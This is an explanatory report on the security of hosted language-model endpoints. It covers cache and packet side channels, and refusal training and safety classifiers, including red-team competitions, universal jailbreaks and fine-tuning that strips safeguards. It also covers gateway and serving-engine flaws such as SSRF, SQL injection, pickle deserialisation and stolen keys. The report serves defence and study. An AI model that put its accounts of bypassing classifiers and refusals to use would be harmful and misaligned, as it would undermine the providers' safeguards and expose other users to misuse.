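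In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used this pattern to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. On a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user, they were right 77.6 per cent of the time when the model's temperature was low and 24 per cent when it was high, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing. These figures assume that the attacker knows all 50 questions word for word. In separate tests on three other forms of speculative decoding, accuracy was at most 40 per cent when users reworded the questions.

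One form of speculative decoding guesses upcoming tokens by searching a store of earlier text. A caller who can see which guesses succeeded learns what the store contains. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations. The obvious remedy is to fill such a store only with public text.

### What each control stops and costs

| Control | What it stops | Main cost | What remains |
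|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Cache timing between accounts | The engine repeats work that customers could have shared | Leaks between people who use one account |
| Sharing only non-sensitive text | Hits on text that a detector marks as private | Running the detector | Mistakes by the detector |
| Delaying replies to cache hits | The fast reply itself | Customers lose the speed gain | Other requests still finish sooner |
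| Padding packets | Exact token lengths | More data to send | Timing patterns |
| Batching tokens | Fine detail in sizes and timing | Text appears in bursts | Patterns across the whole answer |

In tests by Wei and colleagues, padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced the attack's accuracy to that of random guessing, but multiplied the amount of text sent by 230. That figure excludes the other data in each packet, so total traffic would grow by less. Random padding of up to 48 bytes multiplied the text by five to nine. It brought accuracy close to guessing for two forms of speculative decoding, but accuracy for a third remained around 30 per cent.

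McDonald and Bar Or found that random padding cut their classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent on one model. They judged that the attack was probably no longer practical, but a score of 92.9 per cent is weak evidence for that. Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most models they tested, but it only reduced the score from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini, and they didn't know why. A provider could hide the token lengths completely by sending each answer all at once, but users would see nothing until the model finished.

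Separation is the simplest control for caches, but researchers disagree about how much it slows responses. Gu and colleagues expected little effect, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Chu and colleagues found that giving each user a separate cache delayed the first token by 2 to 9 per cent on a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8 to 39 per cent on one with 70 billion. The delay depends on whether caches are separated by account or by customer, because only a cache for the whole account lets all the shop's customers reuse its system prompt.

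Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV to recover some of that loss. It treats new text as private and shares it only after a series of checks. Simple rules screen for details such as phone numbers, a small language model screens for less obvious personal information, and the main model classifies difficult cases. SafeKV's throughput was up to 2.66 times that of fully separate caches. In more than 94 per cent of the measurement periods, an attacker couldn't reliably distinguish cache hits on sensitive text from misses.

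That figure should be treated with caution because the simulated attacker could adjust its queries to the timings it observed, which is a weaker test than an attacker who knows the detector's rules and looks for text it misses. The small model was about 97 per cent accurate on ordinary prompts but only about 50 per cent on longer ones whose sensitivity depended on context. A detector built around personal details might also treat a confidential product plan as harmless. SafeKV has a monitor that makes text private again after suspicious use, but the paper gives its trigger as a high ratio of users to hits in one place and a low ratio in another.

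Random delays are a poor substitute for separate caches. Sun and Xiao found that a provider would have to delay each response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the case, to reduce their attacker's advantage to 0.1. They also proved that if no customer can detect whether another has sent a given text, no customer can get faster answers from text that others have cached, because the extra speed would itself be detectable. A provider could still save computing time by reusing the cached work and holding each answer until the full calculation would have finished, but its customers would wait as long as if they had separate caches.

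## Refusal training and safety classifiers as controls on misuse

Separate caches and padded packets protect callers from one another, but they don't prevent misuse by a caller who asks for something the provider forbids, such as help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak gets the model to answer such a request. Providers try to prevent this by training the model to refuse and running safety classifiers that can block an answer even if the model doesn't refuse.

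### Four chances to stop an answer

Refusal training happens before release. The provider gives the model forbidden requests and rewards it for refusing them, along with harmless requests that it should answer. The trained model can then base a refusal on everything in the context, and the provider needs no extra software. But the training only makes refusals more likely, and nothing enforces them.

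An input classifier can block a request before the provider uses any computing power to answer it. It works best on openly harmful requests, and less well when the harm becomes clear only in the answer or when the classifier interprets the text less accurately than the model does.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it, so it can catch a plainly harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. It can stop the stream, but it can't withdraw text that the caller has already seen. If the classifier isn't given the question, it may also miss an answer whose harm is clear only in context.

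Reviewing requests after the model has answered can reveal patterns that no single exchange would show. The caller already has the answer by then, but the provider can still suspend the account and improve its classifiers. The review depends on complete logs, which privacy rules may not allow. OWASP recommends matching the response to the strength of the evidence, because an aggressive response to a false alarm disrupts legitimate work and too many alerts wear out reviewers.

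OpenAI combines several of these layers on GPT-5.6. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), the company trains the model to refuse, screens answers during generation and looks for misuse across accounts. It may also pause a high-risk request while a more capable model reviews it, which delays some legitimate customers.

### Two reasons refusal training fails

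One weakness of refusal training is that the model has competing objectives. Its provider trains it to follow instructions and also to refuse some of them. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes jailbreaks as exploiting the gap between these aims. A caller can word a request so that the model's training to be helpful conflicts strongly with its training to refuse.

Under the softmax formula, rewording a request can make a refusal less likely without lowering the refusal's own logit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model can begin its reply with either a refusal or an answer, and that their logits are 4 and 1. The probability of a refusal is about 95 per cent. If rewording the request raises the answer's logit to 5 and leaves the refusal's at 4, the probability of a refusal falls to 27 per cent.

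Safety training generalises less widely than a model's capabilities do. A model learns languages, file formats and technical subjects from an enormous amount of text, while its refusal training covers a much smaller set of examples. A forbidden request may therefore come in a form that the model can interpret but that its refusal training never covered.

More examples of refusals can narrow this second gap, but they don't remove the first problem, because a model that stopped following instructions would be useless. Greater capability doesn't solve either problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, that scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The institute also points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack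 if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not.

### Why providers worry most about universal jailbreaks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a subject and produces detailed, specific answers. A jailbreak that works once may give a caller one forbidden paragraph, while a universal jailbreak in effect gives the caller a version of the model without safeguards.

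This matters most for projects with many difficult steps. A novice who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need help with most of them, and couldn't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues used a simplified model, based on their most successful tester, in which an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6 per cent. With a jailbreak that worked 95 per cent of the time, the chance would be 60 per cent.

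In practice, the steps are not independent or equally hard, and an attacker can fill some gaps from a textbook. Sharma and colleagues describe their model as an illustration rather than an estimate. The argument is also weaker in cybersecurity, where one answer containing a working exploit could do a lot of damage.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a system for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system scores each jailbreak from zero to three on the capability an attacker gains, the range of tasks it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Capability gain matters most, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a low rating however easy it is to find. If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 bypass is right, that bypass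 would presumably score low. The Forum is taking comments until December 21st and advises against relying on the draft before then.

### Classifiers trained from a written policy

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the constitution can permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with buying restricted chemicals. It includes permitted content because a classifier trained only on forbidden content would tend to block anything on a similar subject.

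A language model without refusal training uses the policy to write requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software then varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak styles. Another automated process generates new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless material collected from contractors and trains the classifiers on the whole set. To cover another subject, Anthropic can change the policy and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

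The original system had one classifier for the input and another for the output. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, Anthropic gradually shifts from using each estimate separately to using the highest estimate so far:

pₜ = max(s₁, s₂, … sₜ)

Here sₜ is the classifier's estimate after token t. If the estimates for four tokens are 10, 30, 90 and 20 per cent, the running maximum is 10, 30, 90 and 90 per cent. This matches how the system works in use, because if it stops the answer at the third token, a lower estimate at the fourth can't undo that decision.

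Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to a competition, and counted 183 of them as active. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to them and, for most of the competition, let them submit a second attempt after learning which of their answers had passed, which is feedback a real attacker wouldn't get.

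The effort took an estimated 4,720 hours, based on usage logs, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic describes it as over 3,000 hours. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, and none answered more than five with similar detail. The best reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, which suggests that even their scores overstate how much useful information they obtained.

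Anthropic traced one apparently successful report to a fault in the surrounding software, which let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A provider therefore has to test the whole service, including the code that stops a flagged answer from streaming.

The prototype was also impractical, because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built a version with smaller classifiers, more examples of permitted content and a policy on chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Its refusal rate on ordinary conversations was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and it required 23.7 per cent more computing.

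In the sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that this increase was not statistically significant, but that the increase on chemistry questions was more noticeable. The average can therefore understate how often people who ask mainly about chemistry, such as chemistry teachers, are refused.

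The testers who spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak attacked the prototype, whereas the small rise in refusals was measured on this later version. In a public test Anthropic held in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions on chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

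Anthropic points out that the participants had an automated grader to tell them when they had succeeded, and that the company didn't change the classifiers during the test. In real use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered alarms. That is a fair defence of the service as a whole, but a real attacker isn't limited to a week and would have no reason to tell the company about a method that worked.

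### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. Suppose an endpoint receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier detects 95 per cent of the malicious requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The share of its alarms that are correct is:

share correct = (d × m) / (d × m + f × h)

Here d is the detection rate, m is the number of malicious requests, f is the false positive rate and h is the number of harmless requests. The classifier correctly flags 95 malicious requests and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are correct.

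The provider's response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the error rate. Blocking one harmless request in 1,000 may be tolerable, but treating everyone who triggers an alarm as a suspected criminal would be wrong in over 99 per cent of cases. At five minutes each, reviewing all the alarms would take an employee about 840 hours. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 for half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate.

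Repeated alarms from one account are more informative than a single alarm. If errors are independent, a harmless customer who sends 100 requests has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of triggering two or more alarms. But errors are often not independent, since a toxicologist who asks about poisons all day may trigger the classifier repeatedly for the same innocent reason.

### A cheap first stage and a costly second one

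A provider can reduce the compute needed to check requests by running a lightweight classifier on all of them and sending only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on classifiers for Google's models, credits a 2001 system for recognising objects in images with showing that a lightweight first layer could quickly rule out most of the harmless cases.

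Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything. But it must catch nearly every attack, since the second stage only checks requests that the first forwards. If the first stage forwards 99 per cent of malicious requests and the second catches 96 per cent of those, the system detects about 95 per cent overall.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which works this way. Anthropic ran it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The first stage sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all traffic for refusal.

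Applied to the 10 million requests in the example, those rates would send 550,000 requests to the second stage and refuse about 5,000. The second classifier, which needs more computation, would check only about one-eighteenth of the requests. Using two stages therefore makes checking much less computationally demanding, and in this example it can halve the false alarms. But even if the system caught all 100 malicious requests, at least 98 per cent of the refusals would still be mistakes, so a refusal would be weak evidence that a request was malicious.

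#### Reading the question and the answer together

The successor also corrects a weakness in the original design, which checked inputs and outputs separately. Testers had found that a harmful request could pass the input classifier and its answer could pass the output classifier, even when the two together were plainly dangerous. The successor uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the question as the model generates the answer.

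Disguising a request can also make the model less useful to an attacker. In tests on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one disguise and 32.3 per cent with another. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

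The exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computing than the original pair, so Anthropic put a smaller model in front of it. The smaller model used about a third as much computing per exchange as the larger one and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. Together, the two stages therefore used about 43 per cent of the computing needed to check everything with the larger model, and the first stage accounted for about 77 per cent of that. To save much more, Anthropic had to reduce the computing used by the first stage.

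It replaced the small model with a linear probe, which uses the same formula as the logistic regression described earlier. The inputs are numbers Claude has already calculated while writing its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate small classifier.

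In training, Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual word isn't enough to indicate harm. It also gives more weight to the parts of an exchange that look most harmful. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to flag the harmless opening of every answer that later becomes dangerous.

When the probe sends an exchange to the second stage, the system combines both scores:

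final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, which is below a threshold of zero. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, but this is less of a problem when the decision also depends on another classifier's score.

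The table shows Anthropic's tests of four designs. A serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The cost column shows how much computing each design's classifiers use, with the original design set at 100.

| Design | Serious weaknesses | Testers' queries | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
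|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in computing is the clearest improvement. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1 per cent of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The company also reports an 87 per cent fall in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the 0.38 figure came from a small sample and an earlier version. Refusals were about a third lower than with the separate classifiers in the table.

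The evidence on security is promising but weaker than it first appears. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. With only one discovery, a gap at least this favourable to the last design in the table would appear about 15 per cent of the time even if the first and last designs were equally weak and each query had the same chance of success. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Experts outside the competition found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools.

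### Why a near-zero attack rate can mislead

An adaptive evaluation lets attackers adjust to a defence, whereas a fixed test runs a list of previously collected attacks. Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, which makes them useful for noticing when an update has broken a defence, but their results are a poor guide to what a determined attacker will do.

Suppose a classifier blocks all 1,000 attacks on a list. If those attacks were a random sample of everything attackers might try, the true success rate of attacks would probably be below 0.3 per cent. But if a single method outside the list works, attackers will use it every time instead of choosing at random, and its success rate could be close to 100 per cent. The developer may also have trained the classifier on examples similar to those on the list.

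Anthropic sensibly tested its later classifiers on 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from one part of their training. The results show some ability to handle unfamiliar attacks, but the attempts came from a fixed list and couldn't be adapted to the defence, as participants in the public test could adapt theirs. Similarly, the updated Fable 5 classifier's high success rate against the technique that Amazon's researchers reported is weak evidence of how well it would handle a new one.

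Researchers don't always agree on what counts as an adaptive attack. Two researchers on the survey by Zhou and colleagues independently classified the same 30 studies, and they agreed least on whether a defence had faced adaptive attacks. The label "adaptive" in a paper's abstract is therefore less useful than an account of who attacked the system, what they knew, how long they had and whether they could learn from failed attempts.

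FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, compared four leading models' resistance to universal attacks in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts an attack as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. FAR.AI found such attacks for under $300 on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

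These results are good evidence that some providers have invested much more in safeguards than others. But FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques and held some attacks back, and it warns that passing the test doesn't certify a model as secure. An attacker can also move to a weaker model when a stronger one refuses.

Human skill can greatly change the result of a jailbreak test. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on Grok 4.5 produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 expert-guided attacks produced 385. If each attack counts once, the success rate rose from 6 to 77 per cent against the same safeguards.

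The UK AI Security Institute reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for its trends report. But the time an expert needed to defeat the biological safeguards rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours of testing, according to CybersecAsia. GPT-5.6 includes further detection.

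Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that any finite set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it. The proof doesn't identify the prompt or show how hard it is to find. Vassilev aims to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have, by continually searching for weaknesses, fixing them and limiting the damage from successful attacks.

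The hours and dollars an attack takes are more useful than a success rate for this purpose, but they are hard to compare across studies. Seven hours of a government expert's time can't be compared directly with 1,736 hours of effort by competition entrants, and the studies used different models and definitions of success. The most informative comparison keeps the attackers, questions and budget the same and changes only the defence.

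### Fine-tuning access

Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusal training by adjusting some of the same parameters, whereas jailbreaks leave the model unchanged. Help Net Security reports that researchers at Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab used fine-tuning to bypass the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72 per cent of cases and those of GPT-4o in 57 per cent. This report is second-hand and gives no details of the model versions or the tests, so it is better evidence that the risk exists than of its size.

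The UK AI Security Institute warns that weaknesses created by fine-tuning access may be hard to fix. A provider can screen the training examples a customer uploads, but it has to judge their effect on the model as well as their content. Separate input and output classifiers are valuable because the customer's training doesn't alter them. A linear probe may be less reliable because it reads the model's internal activations, which fine-tuning could change, so the provider should retest it on the fine-tuned model.

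Most customers have ordinary reasons to fine-tune. An online shop might train its assistant on 2,000 old letters so that it answers complaints in the company's usual style. The provider could test the resulting model on a list of forbidden requests before the shop starts using it. That would catch an obvious loss of refusals, but because the test is fixed, a customer who meant to remove the safeguards could train the model to pass it.

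## Software flaws and stolen keys around the endpoint

A request passes through ordinary software on its way to and from the model. If the online shop uses a gateway, the customer's question about her kettle goes from the shop's server to the gateway, then to the provider's web server, the serving engine and the prefix cache. A programming error in any of these can expose prompts, keys or the whole machine, even when the model behaves as its developers intended. Refusal training and classifiers don't help, because the attacker doesn't need the model to write anything.

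Many of the flaws researchers disclosed in 2026 were in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects applications to more than 100 model providers. Its code is public, its owners hired outside auditors, and popular software gets more scrutiny, so the number of disclosed flaws doesn't show that LiteLLM is worse than its rivals.

### Why a gateway is worth attacking

A gateway stores an API key for every provider a company uses and handles every prompt and answer. Infosecurity Magazine explains that gateways often also manage users' permissions and logs.

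Suppose a company has ten applications that each use four providers. Without a gateway, it might have 40 keys in ten places, and a thief who breaks into one application gets four keys and that application's conversations. With a gateway, the company has only four provider keys and can replace them all in one place, but a thief who breaks into the gateway gets all four keys and the traffic of all ten applications.

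The thief may also be able to change the traffic. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a demonstration in which a compromised gateway inserted tool calls to attack agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. An agent has no obvious way to tell that the model didn't write these calls. Even CaMeL would probably fail, because its interpreter runs whatever program arrives from the privileged model, and a compromised gateway could replace that program on the way.

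The damage can spread beyond AI systems. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a route from LiteLLM to cloud credentials. Wiz recommends protecting gateways as carefully as a company's most critical systems, rather than treating them as developer tools. According to Wiz's own data, about a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM.

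### Missing checks on users

Software has to establish who a user is (authentication) and what that user is allowed to do (authorisation). LiteLLM had errors in both.

CVE-2026-35029 was a missing authorisation check that let anyone who had logged in, not just administrators, change the gateway's settings. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, a user with read-only access could use the flaw to read files on the server, lock out the administrators and make the gateway run code from elsewhere.

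Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), who run LiteLLM, point out in *Security Update* that the attacker needed a valid key for the gateway. This requirement kept out strangers, but an employee, a contractor or anyone with a stolen key could still have taken over. LiteLLM now requires the administrator's role for these changes. It also pays researchers up to $3,000 for reporting flaws, but the program initially covered only supply-chain attacks and flaws that need no key, so CVE-2026-35029 would not have qualified.

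CVE-2026-59822 was an authentication error that an attacker could exploit without a key. NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* (2026) explains that when LiteLLM failed to validate a key, it could continue with a blank identity instead of rejecting the request. The error affected the part of the gateway that connects models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. If the shop had connected its order lookup this way, a stranger might have been able to call it directly. Defences against prompt injection would not have helped, because the call would have bypassed the model.

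Dholakia and Jaffer also disclosed two errors in how LiteLLM handled logins. With one optional setting on, the gateway looked up saved login details using only the beginning of a user's credential, which another user's credential could share. It also stored most passwords as hashes, scrambled versions meant to be of little use to a thief, but it returned these hashes to any logged-in user and accepted a hash in place of the password.

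### Keys sent to the wrong server

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. CVE-2026-59823 let any user of the LiteLLM gateway do this with requests meant for a model provider. The gateway exposed the provider's key in the process, so the attacker could capture it without breaking into OpenAI or Anthropic. ITPro notes that the attacker could then use the company's account at its expense.

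LiteLLM has had this problem more than once. An earlier flaw in version 1.38.10 exposed OpenAI keys, according to *LiteLLM Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) vulnerability* in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. In a later case, CVE-2026-84377, also listed in OSV, a caller could change a request's destination while the gateway kept the stored key attached.

The error probably recurs because developers sometimes have good reason to redirect requests, for example to a model on their own hardware. A gateway can allow this safely if it sends each stored key only to the address an administrator saved with it.

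### Data that runs as commands

The LiteLLM gateway had an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks API keys, even though SQL injection has a well-known fix. The flaw, CVE-2026-42208, let attackers read and potentially change the gateway's database, and attackers began exploiting it within days of its disclosure (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*). A similar error, CVE-2026-42271, let a logged-in user run commands on the server.

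Serving engines have had a less familiar version of the problem, which involves deserialisation. Programs often pack data into a compact form to send to one another, and deserialisation is the step in which the receiving program unpacks it. Data in pickle, a Python packing format, can include instructions that run during unpacking, so a server that unpacks pickle data from strangers lets them run code on it.

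CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reports that part of the SGLang serving engine loaded pickle data without requiring credentials. SGLang fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-3059, in version 0.5.10, and CERT/CC advises developers to avoid pickle altogether. Oligo Security traced critical flaws in inference software from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several open-source projects, including vLLM, to the same unsafe use of pickle. It found that developers had copied code files from one project to another. When one project fixes its copy, the others remain vulnerable until someone notices that they contain the same code.

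CVE-2026-105192 is an unsafe-deserialisation flaw in LMCache, which stores a serving engine's intermediate results for reuse. Attackers can exploit it without logging in, and it reportedly had no patch on October 7th 2026. Anyone running LMCache should block outside access to it until they confirm that a fixed version exists.

In vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 discloses information and CVE-2026-116177 can exhaust memory. A disclosure that contains no prompts or keys can still help an attacker exploit another flaw if it reveals a technical detail, such as where a program stores its data. Memory exhaustion leaks no data, but it can let one caller interrupt everyone else's requests, because a serving engine handles many requests together.

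### What attackers have exploited

A flaw on this scale doesn't necessarily lead to an attack. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists flaws that attackers have used, and the agency recommends using it to help decide what to patch first. CISA added LiteLLM flaws to the catalogue at least three times in 2026, including the SQL injection flaw in May and the command injection flaw in June. Help Net Security reported the June addition in *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

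A third listing followed on September 2nd, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). CISA's notice, reproduced on the Czech security site Viry.cz, identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-59822 and cites "evidence of active exploitation". MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the flaw's official record, contains a CISA assessment from July 9th that found no exploitation, so CISA's assessment changed in less than eight weeks. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that Wiz also saw attackers use the flaw. Together these reports make it very likely that the attacks were real, but they don't establish how many gateways the attackers entered or what they took.

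Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports about 3,900 logged requests from 73 internet addresses to LiteLLM's administrative functions. Some attackers tried default keys or no key at all, and others tried to exploit CVE-2026-35029. The average of about 53 requests per address suggests that people or programs were working through lists of things to try.

The fixes arrived over many versions, which makes it easy to install one and miss the rest.

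| Flaw in LiteLLM | Type of error | What an attacker could get | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Missing permission check | Control of the gateway | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection | Ability to run commands on the server | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Request forgery | Provider keys | 1.83.9 |
| Three flaws found by Obsidian | Permission bypass and others, used together | Control of the gateway and its server | 1.83.14 |
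| CVE-2026-59822 | Missing authentication | Use of connected tools | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Request forgery | Provider keys and other secrets | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 |

In October, press reports correctly gave 1.83.9 as the version that fixed both CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823. A company that updated only to that version would still have been exposed to CVE-2026-59822, which attackers were already using, and to the three flaws Obsidian found. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* warned in particular about companies that had updated to versions 1.83.7 to 1.83.13 to fix the command injection flaw and might have thought they were safe.

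### Open servers and stolen keys

Attackers can get into some servers without exploiting a software flaw, because the owners never changed the default key. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone on the internet could reach and found that 294 of them (9.6 per cent) accepted the default master key. Installing every patch would not have protected these gateways, because the software was working as designed.

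Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines make a similar mistake. AlgeriaTech News' *When AI Speed Defeats AI Security* describes a scan of more than 5,200 servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models such as Llama. About 31 per cent, or roughly 1,600, responded without requiring credentials. This figure is second-hand, and some servers may have been left open deliberately, by owners offering public access or researchers studying attackers. These cases probably don't explain most of the open servers.

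The owner of an open server running an ordinary copy of Llama pays for the hardware and electricity that strangers use, though the server exposes no secret weights. The harm is greater if the server runs a model trained on private records or can reach internal tools. An open gateway is usually worse than either, because strangers can spend the owner's money with every provider it connects to.

A stolen key is also easy to resell. The thief can put his own gateway in front of a collection of stolen keys, charge less than the providers, and switch to another key when an owner cancels one. Buyers need no technical skill and may not know the access is stolen. Proxy networks used for distillation already spread requests over many accounts in much the same way.

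The scans count servers that thieves could use, not keys they have stolen or sold, so they don't measure the size of this market. The market is hard to measure because a thief's requests look like the customer's own, and the customer may notice nothing until the bill arrives.

### Network limits

The shop's customers need access to its website but not its gateway. If the gateway accepts connections only from the shop's own servers, a stranger can't try a default key or exploit CVE-2026-59822 directly, even before the shop installs the patch. This is the cheapest protection against most of these attacks, but it does little against someone who already controls a machine inside the network.

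Administrative functions should have a separate address that applications can't reach. Applications only need to send prompts, and with this separation a thief with an application's key could not have reached the settings that CVE-2026-35029 exposed. Check Point, the security company that publicised the flaw, also recommends testing whether users with limited roles are actually limited. An administrator who only checked the list of roles in a vulnerable version of LiteLLM would have seen nothing wrong.

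Separate administration wouldn't have stopped CVE-2026-59823, because any user could send the requests involved. Restricting outgoing connections would have been more useful. A gateway usually needs to contact only a few providers, so a firewall can block every other destination, including a server set up to collect keys. The list of allowed destinations has to be narrow. In CVE-2026-35029, the malicious code could come from cloud storage, and a company that allowed its gateway to use the same storage service might not have blocked it. The main drawback is that someone has to update the list whenever the company adds a provider or tool.

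### Patching without installing an attack

Companies should patch gateways quickly, because attackers exploited the SQL injection flaw within days. But a new release can itself be malicious. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* describes how TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which sent cloud credentials and keys to the attackers. Dholakia and Jaffer date the incident to March. The security company Brandefense mentions another attack in October involving version 1.107.0, but a passing reference in a vendor's blog is weak evidence.

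Installing every release automatically exposes a company to tampered releases, but waiting a month leaves known flaws open for longer. A reasonable compromise is to try each security update first on a machine that holds no real keys, check where it tries to connect, and then install exactly the same files on the live gateway. Restricting outgoing connections also helps, because malicious software can't easily send keys to a server that the firewall blocks.

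### Limiting what a stolen key can do

The damage from a stolen key depends on how fast the thief can spend, how long the key works and whether it has a spending limit:

maximum bill = the smaller of (spending per hour × hours the key works) and the limit

If a thief with a stolen key can spend $200 an hour and the owner takes three days to notice, the bill is $14,400. A key that expires after an hour would reduce the bill to $200, and a $1,000 spending limit would cap it even if the key never expired. But a short-lived key gives little protection if the thief still controls the system that issues new ones.

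Each key should also permit only what its application needs. The shop's assistant needs to send requests to one model, but not to read logs, upload training data or create more keys. If each application has its own key, the owner can tell from the bill which application's key was stolen and cancel it without interrupting the others.

Keys that an attacker has already copied still work after the gateway is patched. Check Point recommends replacing provider keys if there is any sign that someone entered the gateway before it was patched. Replacing them whenever a vulnerable gateway was open to the internet would be safer, because an attacker with control of the server might have erased the signs. In the example of ten applications, that means replacing only four keys. The company should install the patch first, or the attacker could steal the new keys in the same way. Any prompts and answers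 the attacker has already read remain exposed even after the keys are replaced.

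## Access limits, monitoring and how controls combine

A spending limit on an API key caps the bill no matter how a thief got the key. Several other controls also work without anyone recognising a particular attack. Providers check who is opening an account, limit each account's usage, and look for patterns across its requests. These measures make sending many requests slow, expensive or conspicuous, so they do little against an attack that needs only one.

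### Attacks that need many requests

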